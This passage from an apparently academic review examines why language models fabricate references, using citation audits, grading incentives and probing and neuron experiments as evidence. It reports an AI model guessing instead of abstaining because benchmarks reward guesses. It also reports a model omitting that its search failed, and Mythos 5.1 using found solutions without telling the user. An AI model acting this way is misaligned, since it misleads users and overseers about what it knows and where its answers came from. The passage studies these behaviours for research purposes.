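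Learning the format does not force a model to fill every field. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reconstructed database records for 50 publications. It left the DOI blank for 38 of them and gave wrong DOIs for the other 12. The date field required a day and a month, and the model usually entered 1 January of the publication year, a default that requires no knowledge of either. The format view explains why an invented reference looks right, but something else must influence whether the model writes one.

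### Accuracy by field in nine models

The largest set of measurements by field comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine models with openly available weights, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for references on 50 computer-science topics. They requested 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles, such as APA and IEEE, which produced about 108,000 references in all. The models had no access to search. The researchers checked each reference against OpenAlex and had another model with web search re-examine the doubtful ones. (They also looked for signs of invention inside one model, which is a separate question.)

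Every model was least accurate at listing authors. When the models gave 15 references at a time, none listed the authors correctly in more than 13.3% of them. Among the other fields, titles and years were usually the most accurate, venues were somewhat less accurate, and DOI accuracy varied widely between models.

Accuracy fell when the models were asked for more references. For Mistral Small, the share of correct titles went from 52.7% with five references to 34.1% with 15. Within a list, the first two references were the most reliable, and accuracy dropped at the third and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models use up their most reliable memories early. That fits the frequency view, because the best-known works on a topic are likely to be listed first. The format view adds that the list continues because a request for 15 references creates 15 slots to fill.

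Citation style had no statistically significant effect on any field, and error rates differed by less than four percentage points between any two styles. This is a weak test of the format view because the models had to return every reference in the same data structure, with separate entries for title, authors, venue, year and DOI. Asking for Vancouver instead of APA style therefore changed little in what they wrote. A better test would compare free-text references in a familiar style with ones in a style that the researchers had made up.

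### Why studies rank the fields differently

Niimi found a different order: models recall titles and first authors at relatively low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only at around 1,000 citations. Their recall of years is barely related to citation counts. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references, of which 141 were to real works. The table gives the results of Chen and colleagues for the model Qwen2.5-32B, then those of Linardon and colleagues, then Niimi's.

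| Field | Qwen2.5-32B: correct, all references | GPT-4o: correct, real works only | GPT-4.1: correlation with log citations, partly correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 45.8% | 84.4% | 0.60 |
| Whole author list | 16.0% | 85.1% | – |
| First author | – | – | 0.50 |
| Co-authors | – | – | 0.57 |
| Journal or venue | 39.8% | 84.8% | 0.37 |
| Year | 43.0% | 76.6% | 0.04 |
| Volume | – | 70.0% | 0.25 |
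| Pages | – | 70.2% | 0.31 |
| DOI | 54.9% | 62.2% | – |

The results for authors differ partly because the studies scored them differently. Chen and colleagues judged the author field as a whole, while Niimi scored the first author separately. Rao and Callison-Burch counted 90.7% of author fields as correct when they checked only the first author's surname, but 79.6% when they required every surname. In Niimi's study, the co-authors listed for less-cited papers were almost always wrong, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that complete author lists are hard to get right. The high figure for GPT-4o remains an exception. It excludes invented works and comes from a different model and discipline, so low accuracy for authors may not be a general property of language models.

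Another reason titles rank high in Niimi's results is how he chose the records. He analysed the 68 that matched a real paper but contained some error, and he matched them mainly by title. A reference with a badly wrong title would therefore have counted as invented and been excluded.

The findings on years differ because the studies measured different things. A correlation near zero means famous papers were no more likely than obscure ones to have the right year, but it does not show how often the year was right. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when research on a topic was active and draws a year from that period. A simpler possible explanation is his prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as an example year. A prompt that pushes the model towards one year would weaken any link between a paper's fame and the accuracy of its date.

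### Whether the fields fail independently

A model that knew only the format and guessed each field separately would almost never get a whole record right. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies allow a rough test. If the five fields were independent, the share of completely correct records would be the product of the five accuracies:

0.160 × 0.458 × 0.430 × 0.398 × 0.549 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The actual share was 10.5%, about 15 times as high. When the model got the authors right, it got everything else right about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 4% expected if the two were independent.

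Part of this gap is mechanical. An invented work has no correct authors, title or DOI, so all its fields fail together even if the model treats them separately. If a share r of the references name real works, and the fields are independent within that group, each field's accuracy among real works is its overall accuracy divided by r. The expected share of perfect records is then 0.0069/r⁴. That share is 7.5% if r is 0.55, 5.3% if r is 0.6 and 2.9% if r is 0.7. This effect could therefore account for most of the gap or only a small part, depending on how many of the works were real.

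If every correct DOI belongs to a real work that the reference names, r is at least 0.549. But a value of 0.55 is hard to believe, because nearly every reference to a real work would then need a correct DOI, and fewer than half of all references had the right title. A long string of digits should be harder to recall than a title, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this model learned unusually many exact identifiers.

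Another possibility is that their checking procedure counted a DOI as a match even when the model had attached it to the wrong paper. When a reference included a DOI, they used it to look up the work, and OpenAlex returns whichever paper owns that DOI. A valid DOI could therefore match the retrieved record while the title did not. Chen and colleagues do not state that they scored such cases this way, and their second check may have caught some. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o gave for invented works were valid and led to unrelated articles.

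Models may also be able to produce valid DOIs by following a pattern. An arXiv DOI consists of a fixed prefix and the paper's arXiv number, and the numbers run in sequence within each month, so a made-up number in the right range usually belongs to some paper. A model that favoured arXiv DOIs could score well on this field with very little knowledge of individual works. Counting the arXiv DOIs in Qwen's output, and checking whether they matched the titles given with them, would show whether this happened.

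Even when the cited work is real, errors in different fields of its record tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper in every request and let the models search the web. When the year was wrong, the venue was also wrong 87% of the time, although only about 12% of all venues were wrong. Some of this overlap may come from retrieving the wrong version or page. In the study by Chen and colleagues, mixing famous and obscure papers would also make errors cluster, because a model is likely to know most fields of a famous record and few fields of an obscure one. So models must know more than the format. They seem to recall some records more or less whole and assemble others from parts.

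### Confusion between well-known works

Models also assemble references from parts when the papers are famous. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 produced a reference that combined the wording of the 2014 title with the journal of the 2020 paper, listed seven of the eight authors, and added the subtitle "A Review and New Perspectives", which belongs to neither paper. The model had evidently learned a lot about these works, but more than one record begins with the same words, and at each later field the model could continue with any of them.

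Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a false one. He presents it as an analogy and gives no direct evidence that GPT-4.1 works this way.

Knowledge overshadowing is a related error. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it, for a prompt with two conditions A and B, as p(y|AB) ≈ p(y|A), which means that the model answers almost as if B were absent. A citation request might specify a topic (A) and an author (B), and the model would wrongly attribute the topic's most famous paper to that author. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of how many times more common the dominant fact is than its rival.

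This would refine the frequency view, since a record's chance of correct recall would depend on how many copies its closest rivals have as well as on its own. Overshadowing best explains how a famous paper displaces an obscure one, but is less helpful for the Goodfellow papers, which are both famous. The evidence from ordinary question answering is also mixed. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40–70% of models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. If the models had picked at random from equally suitable candidates, one might expect around half, so only the upper part of that range clearly suggests a bias towards popular answers.

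### Separating the format from the frequency of each record

The frequency view and the format view overlap because both depend on repetition, the first of a whole record and the second of the patterns it shares with other records. Most of the evidence on references fits either view. Records of obscure works have few copies in the training data, so a model has to complete them from shared patterns, and nobody can tell from the finished reference whether more exposure to those patterns made the model more likely to invent it.

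Researchers could test whether the shared format matters, or only the number of copies of each record, by training several models from scratch. Each corpus would contain the same number of copies of a set of target records but a different number of other records in the same format, with ordinary prose added to keep the corpora equal in length. The researchers would then ask each model about works that appear in none of the corpora, and the prompt would allow "I don't know of this work" as an answer. If only the copies of each record matter, all the models should invent references at about the same rate. If the shared format matters, the models trained on more records should invent more.

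Extra records could also affect how often a model invents references by giving it more facts to store. To rule that out, researchers could train another model on the same bibliographic facts written as varied sentences, with no fixed order or punctuation. If this model invented fewer references, that would be good evidence that the format itself is a cause, because the model would have just as many facts to remember and only the template would be weaker.

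## The view that post-training and grading reward invented references

The frequency and format views don't explain why a model writes a reference instead of saying that it doesn't know of one. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). Each chatbot gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama to 2007 at MIT. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

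Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves models ignorant of many facts, as their singleton bound implies, and that post-training then teaches them to guess. Developers use post-training to improve their models' test scores, and most tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance.

### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that abstaining is never among a test-taker's best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept.

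Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. The guesser scores 640 and the honest model 600, so the guesser ranks higher despite its 360 false answers.

Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains something false. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

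### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A guess then scores on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper's text gives the cost as two, but its formula gives three.) A model that is 40% confident would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

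| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 40% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated because a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious a model should be. With a stated threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above it. They call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for percentages.

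The same arithmetic applies to a reference list. Suppose a student asks for five references, and the model knows two and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other three correctly. If the grader only counts correct references, guessing raises the expected score from 2 to 2.3. If the grader also subtracts a point for each false reference, guessing lowers the expected score to −0.4, so the model should give only the two it knows.

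None of the ten benchmarks is designed to test references, so the argument applies to them only if a habit of guessing carries over from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. People's preferences could have a more direct effect, as Walters and Wilder suggested. A rater who doesn't look up the references will probably prefer an answer with five to an answer with two. But Kalai and colleagues offer an argument about incentives, not an experiment on references. They also acknowledge that post-training has reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions.

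They do reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. Before this training, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was worse. So post-training can damage calibration, at least on questions with four options.

### Ten models asked for papers

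Models differ greatly in how often they invent references, and post-training is one possible reason. *GhostCite* reports a benchmark of 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, that covers 375,440 citations. The rate of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by the engineer M. Z. Naser, reports separate results for ten smaller or mid-tier models without search. Naser collected 69,557 citations on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and looked for each one in three databases. A program scored every citation from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a real record. The table gives the share of citations that scored below a strict threshold of 80 and the share that scored below a looser one of 65.

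| Model | Citations | No match at 80 | No match at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
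| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser uses the strict threshold for the headline range of 11.4% to 56.8%. But when another model searched the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. The strict rates therefore include many corrupted references, and the rates from the looser threshold are closer to rates of fabrication.

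Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. A model that is confident about only three papers can't do both, so the audit can't separate the effect of a trained habit of guessing from the effect of the quota. Evidence on quotas is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they asked for longer lists, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the *GhostCite* benchmark showed no consistent relationship between the number of references requested and the rate of invention.

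Results across model generations are also mixed. On the strict measure, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that Haiku's developers may have changed its post-training or training data, or may not have tested citations at all, but has no data to choose between these explanations.

In an audit of similar size, *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations* (Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin, 2026) examined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in 74,196 BibTeX references generated by nine models. In the usual definition, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. The study also extracted 127,063 references from 3,541 papers published in 2023 and identified eight fabricated ones, or about one in 16,000.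 Few researchers may have used chatbots for references at that point. Those who did also had a reason to check the references, since a false one can damage a researcher's reputation, whereas most benchmarks do not penalize a model for a wrong answer.

### Why requests for recent papers did worse

In half of the requests for papers from memory, Naser asked for "recent advances", and in the other half he asked for the "most important and influential" papers. The rate of unmatched citations was 74.1% for the recent papers and 55.0% for the influential ones, and every model had a higher rate for the recent papers.

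Both rates seem too high, since only one of the ten models exceeds 55.0% overall and the rate for all citations together is 41.7%. Naser doesn't explain the difference, but the prompts in the appendix suggest a cause. The overall rates include citations from another part of the study, in which the models chose five papers from a list of real ones that Naser supplied and so had little opportunity to invent any.

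The numbers of prompts support this explanation. They imply that each model answered 606 requests from memory, each for at least eight papers, and another 606 from supplied lists. If the models always gave eight papers from memory and copied the listed ones correctly, the overall rate would be about 40%, close to the actual 41.7%. However, Naser's significance test fits a comparison of only about 23,000 citations, around half of what the memory requests should have produced. Naser may therefore have left out some citations, such as repeats of the same work. Leaving out repeats would also raise the rates, because real works recur more often than invented ones.

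Mixing copied and recalled citations also makes the ranking of models less certain. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 citations. If it chose five papers from every supplied list, 3,030 came from the lists and only about 525 from memory. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may have learned in post-training to cite only when confident. That would be good evidence that post-training can teach a model to abstain, but GPT-5-mini's low rate of invented references may mostly reflect copying. Separate rates for the memory requests would settle this.

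The gap between recent and seminal papers supports the frequency view more than the post-training view, because each model had the same post-training for both kinds of request. Rates also differed between fields, from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, where papers appear mainly in subscription journals. Post-training may explain why the models answered at all, but it doesn't obviously explain these differences.

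### What the absence of unrequested citations shows

Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics without citing anything, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause models to invent them and that models have no intrinsic tendency to do so.

That conclusion is too strong, because the instructions told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The zero shows that these models follow such an instruction. A neutral question that doesn't mention citations would better test whether models add references without being asked.

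The program that counted citations could also have missed informal ones. A citation had to include at least two of the following: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. An answer that attributed an invented finding to "a recent Stanford study" would not have counted.

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Some of the prompts left the models free to cite or not. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the results suggest that dropping the request for references may leave the false claims in place and remove the references, which are the easiest part to check.

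The zero does count against an extreme form of the format view, in which models inevitably write references once they have learned the template. Whether a model writes references depends heavily on its instructions, and models learn to follow instructions largely in post-training.

### Models before and after post-training

If post-training causes invented references, a model that has only been pretrained should produce fewer of them than the same model after post-training. Chen and colleagues' study of nine models included both the base version of Qwen3-30B and the instruct version, which developers have also trained to follow instructions. They also tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written.

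| Model | All five fields correct, 5 references requested | All five fields correct, 15 requested | Title correct, 15 requested | Authors correct, 15 requested | DOI correct, 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B base | 5.0% | 2.3% | 32.5% | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-30B instruct | 6.8% | 3.1% | 34.4% | 9.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B instruct | 4.3% | 2.9% | 29.1% | 7.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B distilled | 1.1% | 0.4% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
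| Qwen2.5-32B instruct | 10.5% | 8.0% | 40.2% | 13.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled | 4.0% | 3.0% | 35.8% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The base and instruct versions of Qwen3-30B differ little. The instruct version got slightly more whole records right, and the base version got slightly more author lists right. The base version made many errors, so models can produce false references without post-training.

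The comparison provides much less evidence about bluffing, because Chen and colleagues required a fixed number of references and neither version could abstain. The results measure what the models could recall when they had to answer, whereas the post-training view is about what models do when they can decline to answer. Testing that view would require letting both versions return fewer references, or none, and comparing how often they did.

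The distilled models show that later training can also make recall worse. The 14-billion-parameter model got 10.9% of titles right, compared with 29.1% for its instruct counterpart. Chen and colleagues think distillation favours the structure of reasoning at the expense of memorized facts. This mechanism differs from rewarding guesses, because a model that has lost knowledge will invent more references even if it is no more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

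The result for the larger pair is less clear. Chen and colleagues write that the distilled model did worse in every field, but their figures show it did slightly better in the author field. It trails most on DOIs, where the instruct version's score may be inflated.

### What developers measure in newer models

Most models in these audits are older or smaller than the ones developers now promote. The main public evidence on newer models is in system cards, where developers describe their tests of a model. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 nor OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a separate rate for invented references in its section on hallucinations.

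Anthropic does use a score that penalizes wrong answers. It tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that models answer without search. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, with zero for abstaining, as in the scoring by Kalai and colleagues at t = 0.5. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

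A net score can therefore hide a change in how often a model guesses. A model that got 57% of questions right and abstained on the rest would score 0.57, as would one that got 75% right and 18% wrong. At t = 0.75, the first would still score 0.57, but the second would score only 0.21. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, which fits the argument that abstention depends on what developers reward.

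OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. The test counts errors rather than correct answers, so it probably doesn't penalize abstention the way ordinary benchmarks do. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's card for Astra gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items.

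Another test comes closer to measuring honesty about sources. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer ten times as often as Astra. A model that doesn't mention a failed search could present references from memory as ones it had looked up, although the test didn't measure that.

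Anthropic gave its models programming tasks with the solution already in the files, and checked whether they told the user where they had found it. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. In those cases the model left out a source it had used, which is different from inventing one.

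## Whether a model can tell that a reference it writes is invented

A model that writes a false reference makes an error, though it may have no information that would distinguish the reference from a real one. If it does have such information and still presents the reference without any sign of doubt, it also fails to be honest.

A model that can tell when a reference is invented could leave it out or mark it as doubtful, but models don't reliably do this by default. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports a test in which the prompt asked for a survey-style answer with eight references, allowed only recent works, and ruled out claims of access to training documents. GPT-4o gave 7.4 references on average, but the checking program could match only 0.5% of them to real works.

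### Asking a model about its own references

Research on this question goes back to a paper Agrawal and colleagues first posted in 2023. They asked six models (GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2) for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact wording found nothing. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented, and the other models invented a larger share. The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without access to a search engine.

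The researchers asked the model directly whether the work existed, using three wordings ten times each, and scored the share of "yes" answers. This follows *Language models (mostly) know what they know*, a 2022 Anthropic study in which models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The researchers also tested the model indirectly by asking who wrote the work in three separate sessions. They then had the same model rate how far the lists of authors overlapped, since invented details are less likely to agree.

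The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, or area under the curve. If s is a score for how suspicious a reference looks, then

AUC = P(s_invented > s_real) + ½ P(s_invented = s_real)

for one invented and one real reference picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank references. It doesn't show where to draw the line between accepting and rejecting them, or whether a score of 80% means that 80% are real.

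For GPT-4, the best direct question had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither kind was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

These questions can miss an invented reference when its title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times, because the title resembled that of their famous book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error happens when a model can produce a real title but not its authors, which makes a real work look invented.

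Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can, in a sense, know when it is inventing references. That is reasonable for GPT-4, if knowing means that its answers to further questions would often expose the invention. Their suggestion that the problem may lie in how models generate text, rather than in their training, is harder to establish. A model answering a follow-up question does more computation on a finished title, so it may not have had the answer while writing that title. Even if it did, training that rewards guessing could explain why the model didn't use that information.

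### Newer models and their stated confidence

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a benchmark of real and false BibTeX entries and asked twelve newer models to judge, without tools, whether each was real or false. The table shows six of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. The researchers regard values below 0.05 as excellent and above 0.2 as unreliable.

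| Model | False entries flagged | Real entries wrongly flagged | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.316 |

The best models' confidence now closely tracks their accuracy, at least on this benchmark. Suppose half of a model's references were false and it could judge them as well as Sonnet 4.6 judged these entries. Deleting every reference it flagged would lower the share of false ones to about 9%, but would also remove 16% of the real ones.

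A model's own inventions are probably harder to catch, however. The researchers made most of the false entries by altering real records and had GPT-5.1 write some of the others. Some entries had obvious faults, such as placeholder authors or a future date. Almost every model did worst on entries with swapped author lists or titles a word or two away from a real one, and those are closer to what models write when they invent references. Changing the wording of the prompt also shifted the same model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

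Many models also seem to flag references that are unfamiliar rather than false. GPT-5.1's rate of false alarms rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models, whose training data ran later, showed almost no increase. This is a serious fault in a checking program, because it can lead to false accusations against people who cited real papers. It matters less when a model is citing from memory, since it has little basis for citing a work it doesn't recognize.

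### Reading errors from a model's hidden states

Researchers can also look inside the model for a signal that a reference is invented, without asking the model anything. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the nine models in their study. They put each finished reference back through the model and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its 64 layers. For each field of the reference, they trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the field is wrong. They tested the probes on topics that were not in the probes' training data.

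The probes worked well on the citation fields they were trained on, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but performed near chance on other fields, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59. An invented work has no correct title, authors or DOI, so a probe that detected the work's nonexistence should have transferred at least partly from one field to another. The result suggests that the probes found a separate signal for each field. However, a shared signal might take a different form in the tokens of a title than in those of a DOI, and a linear probe could miss it. Transfer was noticeably better in Mistral Small, so the separation isn't the same in all models.

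The probes read complete references, so their success doesn't show that the model had the signal before it wrote a title or an author. A model would need the signal that early to abstain rather than correct itself afterwards.

### Suppressing and amplifying neurons

A probe can find a signal that plays no part in producing errors. To look for causes, Chen and colleagues searched about 1.77 million neurons for ones whose activity predicted errors in a particular citation field. They kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of 20 runs, each on a random half of the data. This left from 30 neurons for DOIs to 224 for titles. When they shuffled the labels, no neurons met this threshold.

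They then set the selected neurons' activity to zero, multiplied it by four, or set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero, and had the model write about 100 references under each condition. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | No change | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons amplified | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
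| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Suppression raised accuracy on titles and authors by about six percentage points each, which is only about six references. It barely changed accuracy on DOIs and lowered it on years and venues. The random control lowered accuracy in every field, but the difference between suppression and the control narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).

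Amplification lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031). However, the random control covered only suppression, so the experiment doesn't show what amplifying random neurons would do. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. This could be due to general damage to the model or to the nonsensical titles, since a reference with such a title matches no real work.

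The experiment gives some evidence that these neurons contribute to errors, most clearly for titles. It gives weaker evidence that the model can recognize these errors, because a neuron can cause an error without giving the model any way to detect it.

### Checks that need no access to the model

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser tested three ways to spot invented references without looking inside the model. One was to compare the references given by ten models. Of the titles cited by only one model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Another was to run the same request three times. Of the titles that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that recurred.

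Repeating the request works for much the same reason as the indirect questions about authors. But repetition and comparing models both favor famous works, and the comparison would remove a real but obscure paper that only one model could cite.

Naser also trained a classifier that used only the text of each reference, without consulting a database or the model that wrote it. The classifier used 27 features, such as the number of authors, the age of the work and the length of the journal's name. No single feature was very informative, but together they gave an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. False references had shorter author lists on average, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones.

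These figures may be too high, because the data seem to include references that models copied from Naser's lists of real papers. If those lists used "et al." for papers with many authors, the classifier could recognize copied references, which are nearly all real, by that phrase. Models choosing from the same list would also agree with each other more often.

### Whether a probe reads the model's memory or the text

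If features of the text predict invention this well, a probe may be using them too. A model's hidden states contain information about the text it has just processed, including the number of authors and the year. A successful probe might therefore have learned that references to recent works with two authors are often invented, which would not show what the model has memorized.

The results for years suggest that a probe can predict errors without detecting whether the model recalls the reference. Chen and colleagues found that their year probe was most accurate at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done very little processing, and got slightly worse in later layers. At layer 2, the probe can read which year the reference gives, and it may predict errors because some years are wrong more often than others. The author probe was most accurate at layer 46, which fits better with a signal that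 depends on recall.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and other details in long answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87 and a version that also slightly adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90, while measures based on the model's output probabilities reached only about 0.71. When the researchers applied the weight-adjusting probes to text written by other models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

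Most of what these probes detect must therefore be available to a model that didn't write the text. Some of it may be style, and some may be knowledge the models share, since a second model can also recognize a real name. Larger models made better detectors, which suggests that knowledge plays a part, although their probes also had more adjustable weights.

The AUCs in these studies look similar, but the studies used different data and counted different things as errors.

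| Study | What counts as an error | What the detector uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | A title that Bing cannot find | GPT-4's answers to questions | 0.88–0.89 |
| Chen and colleagues | One wrong field in a reference | Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states | 0.81–0.92 |
| Naser | A whole reference with no close match | Features of the text | 0.83–0.88 |
| Obeso and colleagues | A detail that a web search does not support | Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states | 0.87–0.90 |

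The table can't show whether hidden states contain more information than the text alone. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe and a text classifier on the same references with the same labels.

### A test for self-knowledge

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates a model's information about itself from what any model could infer. They tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. They took the states at the end of the question, before any answer.

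Across all questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over the other model's. The two models were right and wrong on the same factual questions about 80% of the time, so the other model's states were a good substitute. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics. This is evidence that models have a small amount of self-knowledge about facts. References are probably closer to the factual questions, because a model has to recall a record rather than work it out.

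*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

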